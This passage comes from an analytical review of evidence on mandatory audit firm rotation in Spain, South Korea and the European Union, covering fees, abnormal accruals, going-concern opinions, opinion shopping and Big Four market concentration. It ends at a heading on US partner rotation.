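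In *Does mandatory audit firms rotation enhance auditor independence?* (2009), Ruiz-Barbadillo, Gómez-Aguilar and Carrera compared how often auditors publicly warned that a financially distressed company might not survive (a going-concern opinion) before and after the repeal. They found no evidence that auditors were more likely to issue this warning while the limit was law.

The result is modest evidence against the idea that a distant deadline makes auditors braver. The rule was repealed two years before it would have forced any change, and some auditors may have expected the repeal. Auditors also generally knew their clients less well before 1995 than after, because most Spanish audits had only just begun in the early 1990s. If this unfamiliarity made them slower to recognise trouble, it could have hidden a greater willingness to report it.

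The study cannot measure the effects of a forced change of auditor, because none took place. No Spanish auditor was in a compulsory final year, when the Italian evidence suggests audits would be strictest. Since the law never made a new firm take over, the study also cannot show whether a new auditor would notice problems the old one had missed, or how much its work would suffer while it learned about the client.

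Spanish auditors may have had little to fear from being strict, which could explain the result. In *Do Spanish Firms Change Auditor to Avoid a Qualified Audit Report?*, Gómez-Aguilar and Ruiz-Barbadillo (2003) studied the years 1991 to 1996, when 135 of the companies in their sample changed auditor. They found that companies were no more likely to change auditor if the auditor had published reservations about their accounts. If auditors had little reason to fear dismissal, rotation would have relieved them of a pressure that was already weak. But an auditor who expected to be dismissed might have kept its reservations to itself, and such cases would not show up in the data.

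Research on tenure in Spain offers more support for rotation. Garcia-Blandón and Argilés-Bosch argued in *Audit firm tenure and independence* that results for distressed companies may not apply to others, so they looked at every kind of reservation in the audits of Spanish public companies from 2002 to 2009. By their measure, longer tenure was associated with weaker audits. *Audit tenure and audit qualifications in a low litigation risk setting* (2013) also reports that auditors published fewer reservations the longer they had served, even after allowing for the quality of the accounts. The familiarity threat would predict this. However, other Spanish studies found no harm from long tenure. *El efecto de la rotación de socio en la calidad de la auditoría*, by Gómez Aguilar, Biedma López and Ruiz Barbadillo, covers 1998 to 2010 and did not find that a voluntary change of firm affected audit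 quality. All these companies chose when to change auditor, so the selection problem applies to both sets of results.

### Fees after 2016

Firm rotation finally took effect in Spain through the EU's 2014 reform, which sets a general limit of ten years. Spain allows four more years if the company appoints a second firm to audit jointly with the first. The first forced changes of auditor came in 2017.

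*Implementing mandatory audit firm rotation* (Basioudis, Cuellar-Fernández and Garcia-Lacalle, 2024) examines what happened to fees at Spanish listed companies from 2011 to 2018. Its sample of 909 company-years includes 76 changes of auditor, 25 in the first four years and 51 in the last four. By the paper's estimate, the law forced 13 of these changes, all in 2017 and 2018.

New auditors usually charged less than the firms they replaced. Among companies that changed auditor between 2015 and 2018, the average fee fell 15 per cent, from €4.6 million in the old firm's last year to €3.9 million in the new firm's first. For changes between 2011 and 2014, the drop was 20 per cent. Much of the later drop came from the bank Santander, which paid €20.2 million less after moving from Deloitte to PwC in 2016. Total fees for the other 50 changes fell by only about 10 per cent. Fees still fell in 38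 of the 51 cases.

To separate forced changes from voluntary ones, Basioudis and colleagues used a model that also allows for things like the client's size and debts. Simplified, it is:

log(audit fee) = a + b × (forced change) + c × (voluntary change) + other factors

Their estimates for 2015 to 2018 are −0.593 for b and −0.314 for c. Because the model uses natural logarithms, these imply first-year fees about 45 per cent below normal after a forced change and 27 per cent below after a voluntary one. The exact figures are not very reliable, because the sample for this model excludes financial companies and has only 12 forced changes. A safer conclusion is that forced changes also brought a discount, possibly a bigger one than voluntary changes did.

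This is a little surprising, because some researchers had predicted that rotation would discourage lowballing by leaving a firm less time to recover its early losses. Firms can also recover those losses by selling the client tax advice or consulting, but the EU reform restricted that too. At companies that changed auditor between 2015 and 2018, average fees for services other than auditing fell by 64 per cent, from €749,000 to €271,000. Changes of auditor before the reform had almost no effect on these fees.

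Basioudis and colleagues suggest that audit firms accept lower fees because they now have to keep winning new clients to replace the ones they must give up. They could not tell whether the firms later recovered the discount. Once they allowed for changes in the clients, fees after the reform were still low in the second and third years, and their data include only two years of forced changes. Unlike the Italian auditors in Cameran's fee study, departing Spanish auditors did not charge significantly more in their final year.

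Low fees are good for clients only if the auditor does the same work. Unlike the Italian fee study, the Spanish one has no data on hours, and it does not measure audit quality. The study presumes that quality did not suffer, because auditors still risked lawsuits and damage to their reputations, but the fees would look the same if new auditors had done less testing.

### What Spanish auditors say

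Castillo-Merino, Garcia-Blandon and Rodríguez-Pérez interviewed 14 partners at 11 audit firms between November 2019 and January 2020 for *Effects of the 2014 European reform on audit activity, the audit outcome* (2024). Six of the partners worked for the Big Four.

The partners generally thought the reform cost more than it was worth. Rotation meant preparing more bids, retraining staff and spending extra hours on unfamiliar clients. They worried that a new auditor would miss errors, though they said clients did not usually take advantage of its inexperience. They accepted that very long tenure could make an auditor less critical, but blamed routine more than friendliness with the client. They thought changing the partner and the team would be enough.

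One would expect these answers from people who sell audits, since their firms keep the client when only the partner changes. The researchers also used a convenience sample, finding some partners through personal contacts and letting the audit firms choose others. Each partner approved the notes of the interview. The partners are a good source on what rotation costs their firms, but their opinion that audits did not improve is much weaker evidence, because they would be reluctant to say that a competitor had found things they had missed.

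Their complaint about competition is easier to check. Partners at smaller firms, who had hoped to gain from rotation, said large clients passed from one Big Four firm to another, and compared this to swapping trading cards. The list of auditor changes compiled by Basioudis and colleagues supports their complaint. Of the 51 changes between 2015 and 2018, 48 brought in a Big Four firm. Only three companies left the Big Four for a smaller firm, while five moved the other way.

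One partner explained how few choices a large company may have when it has to leave a Big Four firm. Three others remain, but if one has a conflict of interest and another is selling the company services that an auditor may not provide, only one is left. Most companies must have had more choice than that, or new auditors would hardly have offered such discounts. But a company with only one eligible firm cannot reject a weak bid, and the deadline prevents it from keeping its current auditor.

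## South Korea: forced changes from 2006 to 2010

From 2006 to 2010, South Korea limited audit firms to six years with the same listed company. Hundreds of companies had to change auditor, so researchers can study the rule's effects, which they cannot do for Spain's 1988 law. But no company had to change twice, because a firm appointed in 2006 would not have reached the limit until the end of 2011, a year after the rule ended. The Korean studies therefore cover new auditors only in their early years, when they know least about the client.

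### Scandals, partner rotation and the six-year rule

Until 1982 the Korean regulator chose the auditor of every listed company. *Mandatory audit firm rotation and Big4 effect on audit quality* (Choi, Lim and Mali, 2017) says that bargaining power moved to the clients once they could choose for themselves. In 1997 the government tried to give auditors back some of that power by requiring companies on the main stock exchange to keep an auditor for at least three years, so that they could not immediately dismiss one for being strict. In 2002 the rule began to cover companies on KOSDAQ, a second exchange with many smaller companies.

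Partner rotation came before firm rotation. South Korea introduced a five-year limit on audit partners in 1997, and the regulator cut it to three years in 2000 (some sources say 2001) after scandals at the carmaker Kia and at Korean Air. Daewoo, one of the country's largest conglomerates, had collapsed in 1999, and investigators later found that it had made its finances look better than they were. In 2003, with the three-year limit in force, another conglomerate, SK Global, was found to have overstated its earnings by 1.5 trillion won. The regulator announced that year that about one in three Korean companies was committing accounting fraud.

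Changing the partner evidently had not been enough, and in December 2003 the authorities adopted firm rotation for financial years starting from 1 January 2006. According to *The Effects of Regulated Auditor Tenure on Opinion Shopping* (2024), years served before 2006 counted towards the limit, so a company that had used one firm for six years by the end of 2005 had to change at once. Companies that were also listed on a foreign exchange, or that adopted international accounting standards early, were exempt.

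South Korea introduced several other reforms at about the same time. A World Bank review of Korean accounting lists protection for auditors against unjustified dismissal, a ban on selling certain other services to audit clients, and stronger boards with independent directors and audit committees. Any comparison of Korean audits before and after 2006 also reflects the effects of these reforms.

In July 2008 the regulator proposed dropping firm rotation because it raised audit costs and was not cost-effective. Parliament agreed in 2009, and the rule ended before the 2011 financial year. Choi and colleagues mention two further reasons: the country was moving to international accounting standards, and businesses objected to the cost of double regulation. The main research on the rule's effects came out several years later, so the repeal, like Spain's, is weak evidence of whether audits had got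 better or worse.

### What published hours add

Korean companies disclose both their audit fees and the number of hours their auditors work, so researchers can tell whether a lower fee reflects a lower hourly rate or fewer hours. The Spanish fee study had no data on hours, and the Italian one relied on private data.

Hours are also the most direct measure available of the extra work caused by a new auditor's learning curve. They don't measure the problems a new auditor misses, and the data don't distinguish time spent learning how a client's warehouse system works from time spent testing it.

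Kwon, Lim and Simnett (2014), in *The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality*, studied accounts, fees and hours. They compared audits after a forced change of auditor both with audits by long-serving auditors before 2006 and with audits after a voluntary change while the rule was in force. Abnormal accruals did not differ significantly in either comparison.

Fees after a forced change were significantly higher than fees before the rule, but lower than what companies with continuing auditors paid in the same years, because all fees had gone up. To use invented figures, if a typical audit cost 100 before the rule and a continuing client now paid 130, a new auditor charging 115 would be charging 15 per cent more than the old fee but about 12 per cent less than the continuing client paid. First-year discounts were common in Korea anyway. *The association between abnormal audit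 fees and audit quality after IFRS adoption* attributes them to fierce competition and to clients who often demand them.

Audit fees and hours also rose at companies that had not been forced to change auditors. If auditors had needed the extra hours only to get to know new clients, hours should have risen only at companies with new auditors.

Kwon and colleagues take this as a sign that the rule affected the whole market. That is plausible, since an auditor in its third year might work harder if it knows that a competitor will take over its files three years later. But the other reforms also applied to companies that kept their auditors, and a few years of tougher regulation after a wave of scandals might have raised audit hours without any rotation. Comparing one country before and after 2006 can't separate these explanations, or show how much of the increase at companies with new auditors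 came from those auditors having to learn about a new client.

The additional work also produced no improvement detectable in abnormal accruals. The measure may be too crude, or the loss of client-specific knowledge may have cancelled out some benefit from rotation. *Departing and Incoming Auditor Incentives, and Auditor-Client Misalignment under Mandatory Auditor Rotation* (Bae, Kallapur and Rho, 2013) makes the second explanation less likely, because it looked for two of the expected benefits separately. These were the "Brillo pad effect", in which a departing auditor scrubs the accounts clean before a rival sees them, and the "new broom effect", in which the new auditor finds problems the old one had left. The paper found no evidence of either.

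### Old firm with a new partner, or a new firm

Choi and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion. They identified 334 companies that had to change audit firm between 2006 and 2009 and followed each from six years before its change to up to four years after. In the earlier years, the companies had been subject only to partner rotation. As a second comparison, they used 144 other companies that had changed auditor voluntarily and so never reached the limit.

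The absolute size of abnormal accruals rose after a forced change. It increased from the same companies' earlier years by 3.1 per cent of total assets on one version of the measure and 2.8 per cent on the other. For a company with assets of 100 billion won, reported profit would have moved about 3 billion won further from the model's prediction. The gap with companies that changed voluntarily was 1.9 and 2.6 per cent of assets on the same two versions.

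These sizeable differences measure how far profits were from the prediction, whether above or below it. When Choi's team kept the plus and minus signs, accounts after a forced change were not significantly more inflated than in the earlier years. Some companies' profits had moved further above the prediction and others further below. The Italian researchers disagreed about whether a move below the prediction should count against the auditor, and the same doubt applies here.

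The result also depends on which earlier years are used for comparison. In the first three of the six years before a change, the auditor could still hope for another contract, but in the last three it knew it would have to leave. Accruals after the change were larger than in those last three years, but mostly indistinguishable from the first three. Much of the apparent conflict with Kwon and colleagues therefore disappears. They compared forced changes with long-tenure audits from before 2006 and found no significant difference, while Choi's team compared the years before and after each company's own change and found a deterioration on only some measures.

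The study by Choi and colleagues mainly compares established audit firms with firms new to the client, although they present it as a test of partner rotation against firm rotation. In the "partner rotation" years, the audit firm had served the client for at least six years (9.6 on average), and in many of those years no partner changed. The "firm rotation" years all fall within an auditor's first four years or so. Horton's team in Italy came closer to separating the two rules by isolating the year in which a new partner or a new firm arrived, and it too found no added benefit from changing the firm.

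A better argument against the Korean rule is Choi and colleagues' finding that the longer the previous auditor had served, the larger abnormal accruals tended to be after the forced change. This is what one would expect if the main effect of rotation was to lose the old auditor's knowledge of the company. If familiarity had made auditors lenient, a company that had kept the same firm for fifteen or twenty years should have gained the most from a new one.

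Companies that moved from a smaller auditor to a Big Four firm did better than the rest, which offset most of the increase on the two absolute measures. This result is only marginally significant when the companies are compared with their own earlier years. It also gives limited support to mandatory rotation, because a company can move to a larger auditor without a law requiring every company to change.

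### Slower recognition of bad news

*Conservative Reporting and Incremental Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation Policy* tests whether accounts became less conservative, meaning slower to recognise bad news than before. One of its two models starts from the idea that a company losing cash usually has other losses on the way, such as a factory that is no longer worth what it cost. A cautious accountant records those losses immediately, so accruals fall when cash flow turns negative. Simplified, the model is:

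accruals = a + b × (cash flow) + c × (cash flow, if negative) + other factors

A higher c means the company recognises losses sooner. After a forced change, c was 0.535 lower than in the same companies' earlier years, so for every won of cash lost, companies recorded about half a won less in further losses. It was also 0.613 lower than in companies that had changed auditors voluntarily. The second model, which measures how quickly falls in a company's share price show up in its profits, also points to less conservative accounts.

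This study almost certainly describes the same companies as Choi's, so it doesn't separately confirm Choi's result. Both papers have 334 forced changes, and the yearly counts also match. The model's equations don't adjust for the year, although share prices collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis for reasons that had little to do with the condition of individual companies. A fall in price that never reaches the accounts will look like slow recognition of bad news. The study also wrongly cites Kwon and colleagues as having found that rotation reduced audit quality, when they found no significant change.

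### New auditors and failing companies

The most favourable Korean evidence comes from *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, which has the same main title as the Italian last-term study. It compares new auditors' first audits after legally forced changes with those after voluntary changes. After a forced change, the new auditor was more likely to give a financially distressed client its first going-concern opinion. Clients also had lower abnormal accruals after a forced change, especially those that received such an opinion.

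Going-concern opinions are a more direct measure than accruals of an auditor's willingness to report a problem, so this finding deserves some weight, but the comparison group limits what it can prove. Every auditor in the study was new, so the disadvantage of not yet knowing the client affects both groups and drops out of the comparison. The study therefore compares companies that had to change auditors with companies that wanted to, and a distressed company that wants a new auditor may well be looking for a lenient one. The study gives good reason to think that forced changes produce tougher auditors than voluntary changes do. It has no evidence on whether forced changes produce better audits than keeping the old auditor, which is what a legislator needs to know.

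Three of the Korean studies compared abnormal accruals after forced and voluntary changes, and their results differ. The going-concern study found lower accruals after forced changes, Choi and colleagues found higher ones, and Kwon and colleagues found no significant difference. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, because the going-concern study covers only the first audit after a change, while Choi's team pooled up to four years. The voluntary group also matters, because Choi's consists of companies that changed auditor often enough never to keep one for six years. Some of them may have been used to working with new auditors, which would make forced changes look worse by comparison.

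The studies that compared a forced change with keeping the old auditor all found either no difference or a decline. Benefits might have come later, once the new auditors knew their clients, but the data stop by 2010, before any new auditor had served six years.

### Who chooses the auditor

A rotation rule makes a company leave its auditor but lets it pick the next one. Investors normally treat a change of auditor as a bad sign, because the company may be opinion shopping, which means changing or keeping an auditor to get a favourable report. When the law forces everyone to change, a company that wants a lenient auditor can look for one without arousing suspicion.

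*The Effects of Regulated Auditor Tenure on Opinion Shopping* tests this on 12,867 company-years from 2000 to 2009. For each company-year, a statistical model estimates the chance of an unfavourable report from the existing auditor and from a new one. A company counts as an opinion shopper if it chose the auditor less likely to give an unfavourable report. By this measure, the three-year retention rule reduced opinion shopping by about 14 percentage points, and firm rotation raised it by the same amount.

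Some companies changed auditors only because they had to, and the method could mistake those changes for opinion shopping. The result holds, though, when the sample includes only companies that were free to keep their auditor. A more serious weakness is that firm rotation began for all listed companies in 2006, which makes its effect hard to separate from other changes over time. Once the model allows for differences between years, the effect of rotation is only marginally significant.

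Other evidence also supports the retention rule. The same study cites earlier research by Bae and colleagues, which found smaller abnormal accruals and more unfavourable reports after companies had to keep their auditors for three years. An auditor that cannot lose the client next year has less reason to give way, and it has time to learn the business. Investors may have valued rotation more than its effect on the accounts justified. The study also cites work by Kim and colleagues that linked rotation to a lower cost of raising money from shareholders, which suggests that auditors appeared more independent, whether or not they were.

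Researchers disagree about how rotation affected competition. The opinion-shopping study reports that audit fees became less concentrated after 2006, while Ewelt-Knauer and colleagues suggest that competition may have declined. Both could be right. Among the 334 companies in Choi's sample, the number audited by smaller firms fell by a third after the forced changes, from 156 to 104. Measured concentration could still have fallen if the Big Four were dividing the large audits more evenly among themselves.

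South Korea tightened its rules again after an accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding. Asia Business Daily's *Sharp Increase in Audit Fees After Enforcement of the External Audit Act* links the fraud to companies shopping for auditors that suited them. Under the reform described in the Financial Services Commission's *Revision to the Act on External Audit of Stock Companies* (2017), the regulator chooses a listed company's auditor for three years in every nine, unless the regulator's reviews over the previous six years found no wrongdoing. Lawmakers seem to have concluded that limiting an auditor's tenure does too little if the company still chooses the replacement.

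## The European Union: the 2014 audit reform

South Korea gave up firm rotation just as the European Union was starting to consider it. During the 2008 financial crisis, European auditors had failed to warn about banks in serious trouble. The European Commission opened a public consultation on auditing in October 2010, and in April 2014 the EU adopted a limit on auditor tenure. The limit took effect on 17 June 2016 in the EU's 28 member countries at the time.

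Article 17 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) sets the rotation rule for "public-interest entities", which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. Lawmakers wanted to make auditors more independent by reducing the familiarity threat, and to reduce the Big Four's dominance of the market by giving smaller firms a better chance of auditing large companies. The evidence on independence and quality is mostly opinion. There is better evidence on the Big Four's dominance, and it suggests that the rule did little to help smaller firms.

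### The ten-year limit and its exceptions

A company appoints its audit firm for at least one year and can renew the appointment until the firm has served ten years. For the next four years, neither the firm nor any other member of its network in the EU may audit that company. The CEAOB, the committee of European audit regulators, advises that a break of less than four years does not restart the ten-year count. A merger does not restart it either, because the regulation treats an audit firm and any firm it has absorbed as one.

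Each country may set a shorter limit, and may also let companies exceed the limit in two ways. If a company holds a public tender when it reaches the limit, it can reappoint the same firm for up to 20 years in total. If it appoints a second firm to audit jointly with the first, it can keep the first for up to 24 years. The audit committee must recommend the extension and the shareholders must approve it. In exceptional cases, the national regulator can then add two more years.

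In a country that allows the tender extension, the EU rule is closer to compulsory re-tendering than to mandatory rotation of audit firms for the first 20 years. It still limits tenure somewhat, since the average in Europe was once 30 to 40 years.

Countries used these options differently. Willekens, Dekeyser and Simac counted 17 different combinations among the 28 members in *EU Statutory Audit Reform* (2019), a study for the European Parliament. Eighteen countries allowed an extension after a tender, and nine allowed one for a joint audit. Poland set a limit of five years and Bulgaria seven, while Italy kept its existing nine-year limit. Ireland and the Netherlands chose ten years with no extension. Accountancy Europe (2022), which represents the profession, still found 13 different regimes in 30 European countries.

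These differences are awkward for international groups. In 2018, a German manufacturer could keep its audit firm for 20 years by holding a tender, while its listed subsidiary in Poland had to change firms after five years. The limit applies to each public-interest entity separately, not to the group, so Article 17 does not stop a departing firm from continuing to audit an ordinary unlisted subsidiary, as Grant Thornton did at Parmalat.

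To reduce the learning-curve cost, the regulation requires a departing firm to give its successor access to relevant information, including the detailed reports it wrote for the audit committee in earlier years. This should help with what Arruñada calls hard information, but not soft information.

### The longest-serving auditors left last

The EU did not want thousands of companies to change auditor at once, so it phased the rule in according to how long each auditor had already served:

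| Auditor first appointed | Company could not renew after |
|---|---|
| Before mid-June 1994 | 17 June 2020 |
| Mid-June 1994 to mid-June 2003 | 17 June 2023 |
| Mid-June 2003 to mid-June 2014 | The national limit ran out |

Oddly, this meant that some auditors with shorter tenures had to leave years before those with longer ones, even though longer tenures would be the greater concern if familiarity was the problem. An auditor appointed in 1993 could stay until 2020, or about 27 years. In a country without extensions, an auditor appointed in 2005 had already used up its ten years when the rule took effect, and had to leave almost immediately.

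Because of this timetable, research using data from 2016 and 2017 covers very few forced departures by auditors who had served for 20 or 30 years. Many of the changes of auditor in those years were voluntary, or were made by companies that wanted to switch before everyone else did.

The timetable is useful to researchers, though. A company that had appointed its auditor in early 2003 could keep it until 2023, while a company that had done so later that year might have to change in 2016. Neither could have chosen its date with the 2014 law in mind. Comparing the two groups' accounts between 2016 and 2023 would therefore avoid most of the selection bias in studies of voluntary auditor changes.

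### What audit committees think of the audits

The European Commission's *Study on the Audit Directive* (2022) contains the largest survey of people affected by the reform. Three consultancies and research groups carried out the study, and in 2021 and 2022 they collected the views of 138 audit committees, 37 auditors and 21 users of accounts, such as investors and supervisors.

Of the 137 committees that answered the question about rotation, 44 (32 per cent) said it had improved the quality of their audits, and 18 of those called the improvement substantial. Another 77 (56 per cent) noticed no change. Only two thought quality had fallen, and they blamed the difficulty of finding a capable new firm. Committees that saw an improvement said a new firm did extra work to reach the assurance it needed, and sometimes took a fresh view of earlier accounting decisions.

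The auditors were less positive. Eight of the 37 saw an improvement and 25 saw no change. Three, all from large firms, thought audits had become slightly worse and worried about the time a new firm needs to settle in.

This mildly supports rotation, because the people who deal with the auditor seldom think that forced changes did harm. In Italy, audits seemed to be weaker in a new firm's first three years, and many of the companies surveyed had a fairly new auditor. If that weakness were severe, we might expect more than two committees to have complained.

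But an audit committee can't see the errors that its auditor misses. It can judge whether the auditor asks hard questions and meets its deadlines, which a new firm keen to impress will probably do. The committee also recommended the new firm, so it has some reason to think well of its choice. And 58 of the companies had not changed auditor since the reform, so their committees had no experience of their own to report.

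The answers about independence are less favourable to rotation. Forty-nine committees thought their auditor had become more independent since the reform. Of these, 35 gave the new restrictions on selling other services to audit clients as the main reason, and only 11 gave rotation. Those 11 were 8 per cent of all the committees, even though lawmakers had introduced rotation specifically to deal with familiarity. One committee thought independence had fallen, reasoning that an auditor in its early years with a client has to rely more on what management tells it.

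Users gave rotation more credit. Over two-fifths of the 21 users thought auditors had become more independent, and more than half of that group attributed this mainly to rotation. That is only a handful of people, but their answers fit a suspicion expressed by several auditors, that outsiders may perceive more independence without much having changed in practice.

The Commission's study concludes that the reform "effectively increased levels of independence". The opinions of a third of audit committees and half of auditors don't support so strong a conclusion. Willekens and colleagues were more careful, saying it was unclear whether the reform had improved audits or would do so.

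### Fees rose a little

Willekens and colleagues compared audit fees before and after the reform, using 18,442 company-years from 2013 to 2017 for listed non-financial companies. Their model resembles the one in the Spanish fee study and controls for company size, profits, country and type of auditor. Fees rose by about 3 per cent after the reform. They rose by 4 per cent in countries with a maximum tenure of less than 20 years and by 2.5 per cent elsewhere, though the 4 per cent figure is only marginally significant. These increases are not large, and part of them may be ordinary inflation, because the study does not adjust fees for it.

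Audit fees for banks and other financial companies, by contrast, rose by 17 per cent in countries with shorter limits and did not change significantly in the others. Large banks are among the most complicated clients an auditor can take on, so one would expect the learning-curve cost to be high for them. However, the estimate for the countries with shorter limits rests on only 1,113 company-years.

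Companies outside the financial sector also paid their auditors 28 per cent less for other services, and their total payments did not change significantly. The EU had capped fees for those services, and companies seem to have cut back before the cap took effect. A company could still buy its tax advice from another firm, so the work did not necessarily disappear.

Audit committees recalled costs falling rather than rising. Among the 83 companies in the Commission's survey that had held a tender, 23 said that audit costs fell noticeably and seven that they rose. The average change was a fall of about 3 per cent. Both results could be right, because the model covers all listed companies in the sample, while the survey question covered only those that had just held a tender. Some committees added that the auditor later recovered part or all of the saving through price rises and charges for extra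 work. Italian auditors similarly recovered their first-year discounts, and new auditors in Spain also charged low fees at first.

### Did the Big Four lose ground?

Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of every firm's market share:

index = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The reform was supposed to open up the audit market, but concentration barely changed. On a concentration index where a monopoly scores 1 and a market split equally among four firms scores 0.25, the average for audits of listed companies in EU countries was 0.27 in 2013 and 0.26 in 2017, according to Willekens and colleagues. The Big Four's combined share fell from 91.2 to 89.8 per cent.

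Shares changed more among the largest firms. Willekens and colleagues followed the firm that led each country in 2013. On average, its share fell from 38.9 to 34.8 per cent, while the fourth-placed firm's rose from 10.8 to 16.1 per cent. They interpret this as stronger rivalry. Some of the change would probably have happened anyway, because a firm that leads in any one year has often had a good year, and its share tends to fall afterwards.

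The most encouraging evidence for rotation comes from comparing countries. Willekens and colleagues called a country strict if its maximum auditor tenure, including extensions, was under 20 years, and flexible otherwise. Eleven countries were strict and 17 were flexible.

| Listed companies | Strict, start | Strict, 2017 | Flexible, start | Flexible, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four's combined share | 95% | 87% | 90% | 91% |
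| Concentration index | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Companies changing auditor in the year | 9.8% | 16.7% | 5.1% | 10.4% |

The starting year is 2013 for the first two rows and 2014 for the last. The Big Four's share fell by eight percentage points in strict countries and rose by one in flexible ones. On a simple comparison, strict rotation therefore accounts for a loss of nine points. The gap is wider in the financial sector, where their share fell from 94 to 77 per cent in strict countries and rose by about one point in flexible ones.

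There are good reasons to doubt that rotation caused this fall. Nearly all of it happened between 2015 and 2016, when the rule had barely begun to apply. The concentration index in strict countries had been falling since 2013, and in the financial sector its biggest drop came between 2013 and 2014. Italy also counts as a strict country, although it had already had its nine-year limit for 41 years when the reform took effect.

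The fall looks stranger beside the study's own figures on changes of auditor. In 2016, the year their measured share collapsed, the Big Four gained more clients from smaller firms than they lost to them. About 181 of every 1,000 listed companies in strict countries changed audit firm that year. Five or six of those left the Big Four for a smaller firm, and about 12 went the other way. In the financial sector, about six left and 19 joined.

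The companies that leave the Big Four are usually small. Across the EU in 2016, the median company that left paid €60,000 for its audit, while the median company moving from one Big Four firm to another paid €458,000. A few very large clients leaving could in principle explain the fall, but it may be due more to changes in which companies the data covered, or in the fees of a few very large ones, than to companies choosing smaller auditors. Willekens and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive and do not claim that rotation caused the changes.

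### Comparison with companies outside the rule

A better test needs companies that the new rule did not affect. Sean Ennis and co-authors used three such groups in *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* (2026). The first was privately held European companies, which the rule generally does not cover. The other two were companies in the United States, which considered firm rotation but never required it, and companies in Italy, which had required it since 1975.

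The logic is the same as in the comparison of strict and flexible countries:

effect of the rule = change among companies it newly covered − change among the comparison group

If the Big Four's share fell by two percentage points both among newly covered companies and in the comparison group, the rule would have had no effect on that share.

Ennis and co-authors estimate that the reduction in concentration that lawmakers wanted was "limited or absent".

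Each of the three comparison groups has a weakness. Privately held companies are in the same countries and are exposed to the same economic events, but they are usually smaller and simpler to audit. American listed companies are more like the large European ones, but anything else that changed in the American audit market will distort the comparison. The comparison with Italy comes closest to isolating the effect of rotation, because the rest of the EU reform applied there too, including the limits on selling other services, but Italy is a single country with a fairly small stock exchange. Because the groups have different weaknesses, a finding that draws on all three deserves more weight than the before-and-after figures, and it agrees with the small change that Willekens and colleagues found for the EU as a whole.

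The Commission's 2022 study similarly found that few companies had moved between the Big Four and other firms, that the Big Four's market share was still high, and that the reform had not affected competition as intended.

### Why clients move from one large firm to another

Rotation forces a company to leave its audit firm but does not determine which firm it hires next. Suppose four firms each audit 25 large companies, and over ten years every company has to change. If each company picks another of the four, all 100 audits change hands, which would make the market look very active if measured by changes of auditor, but the four firms still have all the audits.

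Smaller firms also have to give up clients when they reach the limit, and some of those clients have grown large enough to want a Big Four auditor. Across the EU in 2016, 1.5 per cent of listed companies moved from a smaller firm to the Big Four and 1.0 per cent moved in the other direction. In 2017 the figures were 1.0 and 1.6 per cent. From 2014 to 2017 the two flows nearly cancelled out.

The EU tried to help smaller firms at the bidding stage. A company choosing a new auditor must normally hold a tender, and its audit committee must put forward at least two candidates. The tender may not shut out firms that earn less than 15 per cent of the audit fees paid by public-interest entities in that country. The regulation also voids any contract term, such as a condition in a bank loan, that limits a company's choice to certain categories or lists of auditors.

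Companies can still decide whom to invite. In 52 per cent of the 83 tenders in the Commission's survey, the company invited only Big Four firms, and in 64 per cent only Big Four firms bid. Five tenders had a single bidder, so those companies could not offer the two candidates that the law requires.

The main obstacle seems to be the clients' size and geographic spread. A group with subsidiaries in many countries usually wants one audit network for all of them, because the parent company's auditor can then more easily rely on the work done elsewhere. Few firms outside the Big Four have offices in all the countries where such a group operates. Only Big Four firms bid in 89 per cent of tenders by groups with subsidiaries that were themselves public-interest entities, compared with 51 per cent for other companies. The figure was 67 per cent for companies with subsidiaries outside the EU and 54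 per cent for purely domestic companies, but the survey included only 13 domestic companies.

Even the Big Four are not always available. Audit committees said these firms were struggling to recruit, and that in northern and eastern Europe some firms could not bid because they lacked staff. A firm may also choose not to bid so that it can keep selling the company tax advice, which often pays better than the audit. Some companies are also nervous about sharing an auditor with a competitor. Most were satisfied if the two audits had separate partners and teams, but at least one insisted on a different firm.

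Bidding is also expensive. Companies often start the process two years before the change, and a small firm with a slim chance of winning has to weigh the expense against its other work. Each forced change creates an opening for smaller firms, but they also have to spend money on bids to replace the clients they lose. Ennis and co-authors say that a more active market may favour firms with the resources to develop what clients want.

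Lawmakers may also have been wrong to assume that their two aims go together. Stefani and Bleibtreu (2017), in *The Effects of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Client Importance*, built a mathematical model of a market with firm rotation. As Willekens and colleagues summarise it, the outcome depends on how audit firms compete. If they use lowballing to win clients, concentration rises but each client matters less to its auditor, and the reverse happens if they wait for their rivals' terms to run out.

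The conflict fits Arruñada's argument that an auditor with many clients has less reason to give way to any one of them. Spreading audits among more firms could therefore make some auditors less independent. The model does not show which case applies in Europe, though Spain's first-year discounts look more like the first case.

### Joint audits as a way in for smaller firms

The joint-audit extension may have done more for smaller firms than rotation itself. Where national law allows, a company can keep its auditor beyond ten years by hiring a second firm to share the work and sign a joint report. The second firm does not need offices everywhere, because the first already has them.

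In countries that offer this extension, the proportion of listed companies with joint auditors rose from 14.0 per cent in 2013 to 16.4 per cent in 2017, according to Willekens and colleagues. These figures exclude France, where joint audits are compulsory. In countries without the extension, the proportion fell from 4.4 to 3.7 per cent. In the financial sector, it rose from 15 to 29 per cent where the extension was available and fell slightly where it was not. In 2017, about two-thirds of all joint audits in the EU paired a Big Four firm with a smaller one.

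Non-financial companies that used joint auditors paid 53 per cent more for their audits, after allowing for size and other characteristics. Some of that difference may come from company features that the model misses, since a complicated business is more likely to want two auditors. Earlier research that Willekens and colleagues reviewed also associates joint audits with higher fees, but generally not with better audits.

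A joint audit also changes the effect of the limit. The original firm can stay for up to 24 years while a second firm examines the same accounts, which avoids the loss of knowledge that comes with a forced change. But it also leaves the familiar auditor in place, and the second firm may defer to it. As a compromise, some companies with joint auditors replace the two firms at different times, so that one always knows the business.

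### The rule's next review

Amendments to the regulation in 2022 and 2023 dealt with sustainability reporting and a single access point for company information. Nearly all the auditors in the Commission's survey wanted changes to the 2014 requirements, while audit committees and users saw less need for change. Suggestions included making the rotation limits the same in every country, which would make rotation simpler for international groups but require countries such as Italy and Germany to agree on a single limit.

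The regulation requires the Commission to report to the European Parliament and the member governments by 17 June 2028 on how the rules are working. By then the last of the long-serving auditors will have had to leave, and their successors will have had several years to learn the companies' businesses. Most companies that held a tender after ten years and kept their auditor will not yet have reached the 20-year limit.

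## Rotating people rather than organisations: US audit partners and on-site inspectors

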